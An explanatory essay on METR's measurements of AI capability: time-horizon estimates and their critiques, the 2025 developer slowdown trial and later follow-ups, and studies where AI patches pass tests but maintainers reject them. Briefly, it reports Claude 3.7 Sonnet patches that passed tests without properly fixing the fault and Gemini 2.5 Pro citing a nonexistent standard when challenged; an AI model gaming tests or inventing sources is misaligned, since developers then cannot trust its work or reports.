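The uncertainty around that figure is much larger than the correction. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its own tasks and runs, fitting a new curve to each sample, and seeing how far the horizons spread. The top of the Opus 4.6 interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap that models would need about 16 months to cover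 at one doubling every 131 days. Lee reports that David Rein of METR told people the group really meant it when it called the measurement "extremely noisy".

Two months later METR reached the limit of what its tasks could measure. It estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The result showed that Mythos Preview was very capable, but gave little idea of how much better it was than Opus 4.6.

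METR's next major update, released on November 20, 2026, addressed this problem (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). It added tasks that would take people far longer and some more open-ended tasks, and models did less well on the open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

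With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between the doubling times METR calculated in January for the periods since 2023 (131 days) and since 2024 (89 days). The update is good evidence that the faster pace of recent years continued through 2026, but it doesn't show that the pace increased again.

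### Are the tasks too tidy?

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are so unlike real work. Much of his evidence comes from Kwa and colleagues' own list of these differences. A program must be able to mark every task, which leaves little room for judgement. None of the tasks involves working with or competing against anyone else. Few require the agent to use a limited resource carefully, and mistakes have severe consequences in very few.

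METR accepts most of this. It warns on its website that its tasks are much cleaner than paid work, and Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in their own collection. METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons differed in length. It expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model that can handle a day's work in one field might manage only a few minutes of work in another.

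The growth in other fields is METR's best reply to Witkin. If tidy tasks made every model's horizon ten times too long, the chart would overstate the horizons but still show the correct doubling time, because every point would be multiplied by the same amount. The reply holds only if the gap between test tasks and real ones stays about the same size. Naam argues that it is widening, citing success rates that OpenAI and Google have published for work inside their own companies. METR itself finds that models perform much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do.

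Witkin is right that nobody can predict the future of office work from this chart, but he goes too far when he says it is hard to find anything of substance in it. Between 2023 and 2025, models went from completing four-minute programming tasks to three-hour ones, which is a large change in what they can do even if all the tasks were tidy.

### Were the people typical?

Witkin also objects to the people METR timed, whom he calls a very small and biased sample of METR's own peers. METR calculates every model's horizon from these people's times, so if a different group had taken twice as long on every task, every horizon would have doubled.

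METR's testers were not typical programmers, since most had attended top universities. That would tend to shorten both their times and the models' horizons. But the testers were new to each project, which would tend to lengthen both. METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in their usual job.

Individual times also vary widely. According to METR's March analysis, about 80% of times from single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. So a task listed at six hours could easily be a two-hour task. METR's published confidence intervals do not include this error.

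*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on November 29, repeated METR's analysis but also allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. This widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than people in general, by about as much as the testers differed from one another, the true horizons could be 2.3 times longer or shorter. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. One reason to count them is that the people who finish a hard task are probably the quicker ones, so their times make the task look easier than it is.

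The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is expected because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out in comparisons between models.

An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. Suppose METR had timed one-minute tasks correctly but its eight-hour tasks really took four hours. The climb from one minute to eight hours is about nine doublings, but the true number would have been about eight. A doubling time of seven months should then have been nearly eight months, which is a modest change for such a large mistake. An error of this type would also arise if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

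Witkin's complaint about the testers is a good reason to distrust claims that a model can do "twelve hours of work", but a weaker reason to doubt the trend.

### Does human time measure difficulty?

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the care METR put into its tasks and the caution of most of its technical report. But they thought the chart itself rested on a flawed premise, and they objected first to its use of human working time to measure a problem's difficulty.

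People and models find different things hard. A person might need an hour to read a long file that a model can search in seconds, while a model may fail a puzzle that any programmer would solve in a minute. In its March analysis, METR called human time a very imperfect stand-in for how hard a task is for a model, and ranked this among the biggest sources of uncertainty in the results. For example, on tasks that take people about two hours, GPT-5's results ranged from certain passes to certain failures.

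Even so, human time has the advantage that people can picture it, unlike a more technical measure of difficulty. Longer tasks are also harder for models on average, or METR's curves would be flat.

### Is 50% a useful threshold?

When METR published the Mythos Preview result in May 2026, some readers reacted with alarm. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He sees unreliability as the central weakness of generative AI, and a chart based on 50% success cannot show whether that weakness is going away. He also disputed the claim that Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart, because the chart had run out of tasks only at the 50% level and still had plenty of room at 80%.

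The figures support him on the last point. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours, which is well within the range of METR's tasks. The gap between the two horizons was even larger for Opus 4.6, whose first published 50% horizon was almost 14 times its 80% horizon.

Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on how the agent is used. A developer who can check a result in five minutes gains a lot from an agent that completes a day's work half the time, because they can throw away the failures. An agent that sends its work straight to customers would be useless at that rate.

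METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to show a similar trend. That is a reasonable guess, but Marcus is correct that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. If METR is right, reliable performance will follow the same trend with a delay. An 80% horizon that is 14 times shorter than the 50% horizon is almost four doublings behind it, or about 14 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

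The real delay may be shorter, because the problem with very easy tasks probably makes METR's curve overstate the gap between the two thresholds. In the March analysis, other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR's method is therefore more likely to understate the 80% horizon, which is the measure Marcus prefers.

### How much rests on a few long tasks

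In the January version, 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the length of the other 26. No task was longer than 30 hours. Estimating a 12-hour horizon from these tasks is hard because the method needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 failed few. Cotra reports that, of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated at more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

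METR has so few long tasks that a handful can change the result. About 15% of its tasks are public, and when the March analysis left these out, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Almost all of the drop for Opus 4.6 came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research problems that mostly involve making something run better or faster. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these problems, which Opus 4.5 had always failed.

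Opus 4.6's high scores were probably real, but they reflected a particular strength in optimisation that METR's collection of tasks happened to reward. The model also does unusually well on other optimisation problems. Earlier models had seen SWE-bench tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks in METR's collection, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench material.

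METR has responded by adding long tasks. In January this narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, lowering its upper limit from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The November update extended the range again. The difficulty will recur, though, because someone has to spend a week on a week-long task to time it properly, and at the current rate the horizon doubles in less than four months.

### How far the choice of method moves the answer

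The March analysis also tested how much Opus 4.6's horizon depended on choices METR could reasonably have made differently. One test dealt with random errors in the human times, which make some tasks look too long and others too short. METR is more likely to have overestimated the tasks that look longest, and this inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

Nobody can remove the errors directly, so the researcher added different amounts of artificial error, measured how much the horizon rose, and worked backwards to estimate what it might have been with no error. The table shows this estimate and some others for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6.

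| Method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As first published | about 14.5 hours |
| After the March correction | 12 hours |
| Corrected, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Corrected, private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Corrected, private tasks only, adjusted for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The adjustment for errors is very uncertain. Adding about as much error as the data already contained sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. In a simpler check, the researcher treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, and some remained above eight hours. Large overestimates of how long the longest tasks take therefore can't be the main reason for the long horizons.

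He also tested which curves best predicted a model's results on tasks left out of the fit, and a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best. It was also less sensitive to errors in human times, and after adjustment it gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours and 51 minutes. As a single estimate for this model, about eight hours is better supported than the 14.5 hours METR first announced.

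The highest figure in the table is 2.7 times the lowest. That gap is less than one and a half doublings, or about six months of progress at the post-2023 doubling rate. If the lowest figure is right, models reached a given level about half a year later than the chart implied.

These choices matter more for the claim that progress sped up in early 2026. Most of the adjustments reduce the horizon of Opus 4.6 by much more than those of earlier models, because it was closest to the limit of the tasks. The errors in human times, for example, had little effect on 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 appeared to double the previous record in two months, but much of that jump could have come from the method. The chart was therefore least reliable for the newest and strongest models, which attracted the most attention.

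## Did AI tools slow experienced developers down?

METR was running the slowdown trial in the same months that it introduced its time horizon chart. In the trial, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. A larger follow-up, which began in August 2025, suggested a speedup, but by then so many developers were unwilling to work without AI that METR no longer trusted its comparison.

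### How the trial worked

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and each had made about 1,500 commits, or saved sets of changes. The projects were around ten years old, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had high standards for contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

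Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and broke large jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They estimated how long each task would take them with AI and without it. After they had given both estimates, METR flipped a simulated coin to decide whether they could use AI on that task.

The order of these steps matters because developers who already knew the result of the coin flip might have described an AI task more ambitiously or chosen a different one. Several earlier experiments did not fix the tasks in advance and instead counted lines of code or pull requests. AI can raise both counts without getting more done, because it may write wordier code or make it easier to split one change into three pull requests.

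On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, the developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat window and coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could search the web but not use generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported how long they had actively worked, including time spent on changes reviewers requested. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each.

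By chance, the AI tasks were slightly bigger. The developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the rest, according to the first version of Becker and colleagues' paper. The researchers corrected for this with a regression:

$$\log T = \alpha + \beta A + \delta \log F + \varepsilon$$

Here $T$ is the time a task took, $A$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, $F$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation that the other terms don't explain. The forecast serves as a measure of difficulty. $\beta$ captures the difference AI makes between tasks of equal difficulty, and $e^{\beta}$ is the ratio of the time with AI allowed to the time without it. That ratio was 1.19, which is the 19% slowdown. A plain comparison of average times would have given a 34% slowdown.

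The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. The trial is therefore decent evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but its estimate of how much is imprecise. A 100-minute task could have taken an extra two minutes or more than an extra half hour.

### The gap between felt and measured speed

Almost nobody expected this result. Becker and colleagues asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the trial's outcome. After the trial, they also asked the developers how much time AI had saved them. The table shows what each answer would mean for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

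| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts, prediction | 61 |
| Machine learning experts, prediction | 62 |
| Developers, forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers, estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers finished the trial believing that AI had reduced the time they spent on their work by a fifth, but it had increased that time by nearly a fifth. Their beliefs had hardly changed, even after many hours of contrary evidence.

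The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long tasks took, at about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Becker and colleagues also found no slowdown on the tasks for which the developers predicted time savings of a third or more. So the developers could roughly rank their tasks by how useful AI would be, but they consistently overestimated its usefulness.

Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, told Davison for the IBM article *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the work does not fully explain why the gap exists. One clue is that, in the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. People may reasonably prefer an easier method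 even if it is slower. They may also mistake ease for speed, although nobody tested that explanation.

### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not tell whether the other ten contributed. They caution that the trial had too few tasks to test each cause properly, so their findings about individual causes are informed guesses.

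Overconfidence in AI is the first explanation for the slowdown, because the developers didn't have to use it. Anyone who noticed that the agent was wasting time could have closed it and continued by hand, but the developers thought it was helping, so they kept using it.

They also knew their projects very well, which left AI less to contribute. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of tasks a developer had done many times before. AI could help a lot with unfamiliar work. One developer who had never used Git hooks, which run scripts automatically when someone saves changes, estimated that AI had saved three hours.

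The size and complexity of the projects made the work harder for the models. One developer complained of strange edits to unrelated code, which took time to find and remove. Much of what developers know about an old project is also never written down. A line of code that looks useless may be there to support an old data format, which a model can't infer from the code alone.

The tools were also unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. All of them said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In the recordings of AI tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing everything away and writing the code by hand. Benchmarks don't count this human time, which is one reason AI tools can score well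 on them and still slow developers down.

Most of the causes that the researchers considered unlikely are ways the experiment itself could have gone wrong. One is unfamiliarity with Cursor, but developers who used nearly identical editors for both kinds of task still took 24% longer with AI. Another is rule-breaking, but the researchers found AI use in only three of 54 recordings of tasks that prohibited it. In about a sixth of the recordings where AI was allowed, the developer never prompted a model. Both lapses would make the two groups of tasks more alike, so they would reduce the measured slowdown rather than cause it.

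The slowdown was 25% when the researchers used the length of the recordings and 24% when they used self-reports on the same tasks, so the developers did not misreport their hours in a way that favoured one side. Developers who finished every task assigned to them were also slower, by 21%. Old models did not cause the slowdown, since most of the developers used some of the best available at the time.

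The most important unresolved cause is that developers may have done more work on tasks where AI was allowed. They wrote 47% more code on those tasks relative to their expected size, although that difference could easily be chance. If the extra code was useful, the 19% slowdown overstates the productivity loss. But developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than those who said it hadn't, contrary to what this explanation predicts.

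### Nineteen tasks on jsdom

Domenic Denicola, one of the participants, described his experience of the slowdown on domenic.me. He has run jsdom since 2012 and is its only active maintainer. The project reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, and programmers use it for automated testing. Over about a month of weekends in spring 2025, he spent 31 hours on 19 tasks, nine of them with AI allowed.

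He was most surprised that the agents failed to match the style of the existing code. The project was full of example tests, but when he asked the agents to write large numbers of new ones, they left out the link to the bug report, repeated the test's name where it wasn't needed, and tested imagined problems instead of the reported one. These faults would hardly matter in a throwaway program, but he had to catch every one because one person has to maintain the project's million lines of code.

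He had also expected the models to be good at turning web standards into code, because the standards are almost computer programs written in English. Instead they tended to write from memory, which was out of date. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a numbered constant that the standard does not contain, and when he objected, it cited a broader standard that does not exist.

Some of the AI tasks took far longer than he had planned. Speeding up a slow test took four hours and seven minutes instead of the 30 minutes he had allowed, and a batch of tests took four hours and 20 minutes instead of an hour. He warns against reading much into these cases because he also overestimated and underestimated tasks he did without AI, and the AI tasks might have taken even longer by hand. The trial therefore relies on averages over hundreds of tasks.

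Denicola thinks working with AI felt faster because getting an agent to do repetitive work was like a game. He found this more engaging than typing similar code himself, but he doesn't think it was quicker. Without AI, he simply wrote code he understood well.

### A small trial of unusual work

The study had only sixteen developers, but the result did not depend on one or two of them, because Becker and colleagues estimate that three-quarters were slower with AI. The researchers also recalculated the uncertainty using methods that allow for similarities among one developer's tasks. Two of these methods gave intervals similar to the original. A third, which repeatedly drew random samples of developers and then of their tasks, gave a somewhat wider interval. The original interval began at a slowdown of only 2%, so the wider one begins close to zero or includes it.

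A larger problem is that the 16 developers may not have been representative. They came from METR's contacts and from lists of active contributors, and people who relied heavily on AI may have declined to take part because they would have had to give it up for half their tasks. The first trial offers no way to measure that effect.

Many critics blame lack of practice for the slowdown. Nearly all the developers had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor before METR gave them a short training session. Becker and colleagues found few signs that practice helped. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference.

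The trial no longer offers any evidence that experienced Cursor users gained from AI. At first, the only developer thought to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience had worked about 25% faster with AI, which seemed to support the critics by suggesting that developers might gain once they had mastered the tool. After the paper appeared, a second developer told the researchers that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. This developer had been slower with AI, and adding their tasks brought the estimated speedup for the most experienced users to roughly zero. Two people are too few to settle the matter. Denicola, who was new to agents himself, also doubts that inexperience explains much, because he found agents easy to learn.

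He thinks the tools could have helped him more if he had set them up for his project, and METR agrees that better methods might have produced a speedup. The trial measured how competent developers ordinarily used AI in early 2025, which may have been much less effective than the best possible use.

The most persuasive objection is that these projects were unusually demanding, and METR largely accepts it. It lists the developers' familiarity with the code and the size of the projects as likely causes of the slowdown, and says the result is compatible with large gains in new projects or unfamiliar code. In the earlier experiment with GitHub's Copilot, all the programmers did the same self-contained task, building a small web server, and those using Copilot finished more than 50% faster. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives the interval for that speedup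 as 21% to 89% and attributes the contrast with METR's trial to the complexity of the tasks. Complexity probably matters, but the two experiments also differed in their tools and in how well the programmers knew the code, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of complexity.

### A follow-up that METR could not trust

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 and reported on it the following February, when it also announced that it was changing the design (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some of them from smaller and newer projects. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories, and, as before, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. By this time many developers had started using coding agents that work more independently,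 such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

METR reports the results as changes in the time a task took, so a negative number is a saving:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. But the estimates have moved in AI's favour, and METR thinks several problems probably caused its figures to understate the real gains.

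**Some developers would not take part.** More of them than before said they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Developers who expect to lose more time by giving up AI have more reason to refuse. If those expectations are even partly right, those who refused had the most to gain from AI, and the average speedup among those who stayed understates the average for the whole group.

Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Withholding such tasks can make the measured time saving too small. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds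 the two tasks that AI speeds up most, METR measures a saving of only 5%.

METR cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50. Higher pay compensates people for tedious work, so the cut probably drove away more of the developers who most disliked working without AI. It also makes comparison with the first trial harder, because the two rates may have attracted different people.

**Agents can work while the developer does something else.** Suppose a developer gives an agent a task, spends 50 minutes on an unrelated job while it runs, and then checks the result for ten minutes. The task has taken ten minutes of human work. If it would have taken an hour by hand and the developer reports the full hour, the agent will appear to have saved no time. METR says some developers found it difficult to report their time in such cases. They could also have underreported it by forgetting some of the minutes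 they spent supervising.

A related bias arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was.

The hidden gains weren't necessarily huge. METR notes that these problems affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits how far they could have shifted the average. Refusing to work without AI is also better evidence of what people believe or enjoy than of how fast they work. The developers in the first trial would also have said that AI was saving them time. One participant in the second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. That conveys annoyance, but it doesn't show that AI made the work faster. Denicola's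 tasks also felt better with AI, and he doubted that they went faster.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the published data to look for larger gains among the tasks that METR did see. AI saved 6% of the time overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most. If the withheld tasks were more extreme versions of the ones developers were optimistic about, as seems likely, AI would have saved more than 12% on them, though how much more is a guess.

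Some of the new developers worked on the smaller, less mature projects where METR had expected AI to help most, yet the group's estimated saving was smaller than that of the returning developers. The intervals are so wide that this could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that AI slowed developers down in the first trial, in 2025, mainly because their projects were so demanding.

METR concludes that developers were probably getting more speed from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

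### What technical workers report

Since developers were reluctant to give up AI, METR also asked people to estimate its effect on their work. It surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI, depending on how METR phrased the question.

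A large speedup can add little value because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use an agent to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of the days it would have taken by hand. But if the display was never important enough to spend days on, it adds little to the research.

Working at three times the speed means a task takes a third of the time. The late-2025 estimate for METR's returning developers was an 18% time saving, or 1.2 times the speed, and even the most favourable end of its interval is about 1.6 times. The survey covered different people a few months later, with newer tools, and the experiment probably missed some gains, so both results could be roughly right. But there are good reasons to doubt the survey's figures.

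Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, though METR's own staff and their contacts responded far more often. People enthusiastic about AI may be more willing to answer a long questionnaire about it, although METR paid about 70% of the participants, who received $200 on average.

The main reason to distrust the survey's self-reports is the first trial, in which developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. Looking back, survey respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work in March 2025 by 1.3. METR was running the first trial that month, and the developers in it were taking longer with AI. The survey respondents may have been right, since they were different people and were judging value rather than speed, but the trial participants also remembered a benefit.

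METR found other reasons to doubt the self-reported gains. Its own employees, who knew about the earlier result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

### The evidence since

The newest randomised study avoids most of these problems by letting everybody use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, all participants tried to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes (further trains) an existing AI model. METR gave each participant eight hours and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them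 1.8 times as fast.

Participants couldn't withhold tasks and didn't have to work without AI, so they had little reason to refuse. But the pilot can't show how fast they would have been without it. It also used a single optimisation problem, a kind of work at which recent models are unusually strong. It does show that the choice of model can greatly affect a person's speed, so results from 2025 tools may be a poor guide to late 2026.

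A smaller trial did include people without AI. According to clawdbytes (2026), Anthropic researchers had 52 mostly junior engineers learn an unfamiliar code library, some with an AI assistant and some with only web searches and documentation. The two groups took about the same time, and the AI users scored 17% lower on a test of how well they understood the code. The lack of a clear speedup is surprising because METR's developers had found AI most useful on unfamiliar code. However, a trial this small can easily miss a moderate gain.

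Larger studies have lacked random assignment. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used records from more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. The figures reported in *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* (Kim) vary widely depending on what is counted. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by 20%. None of these figures measures time. People may also adopt an agent just as they begin a busy period, and matching can only partly correct for this.

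Wittig and Mailach's review of the research, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used five. The review concludes that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support a simple claim covering every setting.

No published trial appears to have compared experienced developers working on their own projects with and without the agents of late 2026. The best evidence suggests that the tools of early 2025 slowed such developers down on large projects they knew well. By the end of that year, AI was probably saving them time, because the estimates had moved in that direction and most of the known biases would have made AI look less helpful than it was. The savings have probably grown since then, by an unknown amount. A threefold speedup may well be real on some tasks, but the claim that it is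 typical rests on people's estimates of their own speed, and the developers METR timed in 2025 thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

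## How can agents pass the tests while developers get slower?

Two of METR's results from 2025 seemed to conflict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person about an hour, yet experienced developers using similar models took 19% longer to do their own work than they did without AI. METR suspected this was partly because the model's work was scored automatically, whereas the developers had to write code that their projects would accept.

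### Eighteen tasks, marked twice

For its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two of the projects in the slowdown trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library of 8 million lines, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The human fixes had taken 1.3 hours on average. METR ran the hidden tests from each human fix on the agent's patches and excluded runs in which the agent had found that fix on GitHub. METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work.

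The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 patches was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. The table shows how many patches had each kind of problem.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 patches) | Passed the tests (4 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
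| Formatting or type-label errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor-quality code | 64% | 50% |

Every patch had at least three of these problems. Only four patches passed the tests, which is too few for precise percentages, but they had most of the same faults as the others, except for faults in the main function.

The 38% pass rate also rules out one explanation for the conflict, that the trial's projects were much harder for the agent than METR's benchmark tasks when the code only had to work. A model with a one-hour horizon should pass somewhat less than half of tasks that average 1.3 hours, and this one did.

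METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the patches mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Writing the code by hand took about 78 minutes, so an average patch would have saved 36 minutes if using the agent had taken no other time. Unfinished patches therefore can't explain a slowdown by themselves, and supervising the AI must have taken the developers time too. METR calls its repair times very rough, since its staff estimated them by comparing each patch with the human fix.

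Both projects have unusually strict standards, and METR used a basic scaffold, so other projects might have accepted more of the work. The reviewers were METR's own staff and knew that an AI had written the code.

### Four maintainers and 296 pull requests

In March 2026 METR published a larger study, in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's projects: scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx, and the testing tool pytest. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would, but METR did not tell them who had written each patch.

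METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, though on average they rated the patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable. Reviewers disagree about small matters, and a project's standards can change. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment the gap is 35 points, but part of that gap comes from disagreements that affect people's patches too. Even when METR counted every patch that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the models still scored about half as well as on the tests.

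The reasons for rejection changed from model to model:

- **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the fault.
- **Claude Opus 4** won few extra acceptances. However, many of its failures were less serious, because patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality, such as wordiness or ignoring the project's conventions.
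- **Claude Sonnet 4.5** improved mainly on code quality.
- **GPT-5** wrote code of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models.

METR also converted both sets of scores into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Horizon, automated tests | Horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
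| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon fell by a factor of six or seven, although its pass rate fell by much less. The horizon fell more because success declines slowly as tasks get longer. On a curve as shallow as the one METR first published for Claude Opus 4.6, a model whose success rate drops from 50% to 25% on tasks of a given length has a horizon about eight times shorter. The exact figures in the table are unreliable because SWE-bench gives only broad time ranges for its tasks and few of the tasks are long, so METR is confident only that the drop is large.

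The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than scores from the maintainers, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no real evidence of a trend in either direction.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. In the earlier study, all four patches that passed had too few tests.

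### Did the tests reject good patches?

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the automated tests. If the tests often fail good patches, this assumption makes the models look worse than they are. METR checked by showing the maintainers 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. But OpenAI's audit, published a few weeks earlier, implied that about 16% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed.

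The two findings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI counted tasks with unfair tests or descriptions, but a patch that fails an unfair test can also be bad. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, so they were not a random sample.

Suppose 16% of the tasks from METR's three projects are flawed too, and that for every flawed task, every model wrote a patch as good as the human one but failed the tests. Correcting for this would raise the models' adjusted scores from the maintainers by 16 points and cut the gap from 24 points to 8. More realistically, the maintainers would have accepted these patches about as often as the AI patches that passed, which is a little over half the time after adjustment, and the gap would be about 15 points. Unfair tests could therefore explain a good part of METR's result, but probably not most of it.

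### Have newer models closed the gap?

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with 2026 models and live maintainers who don't know which patches are AI-written. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers write down what they would require before merging a change, and automated tests and language models check the patches against those requirements.

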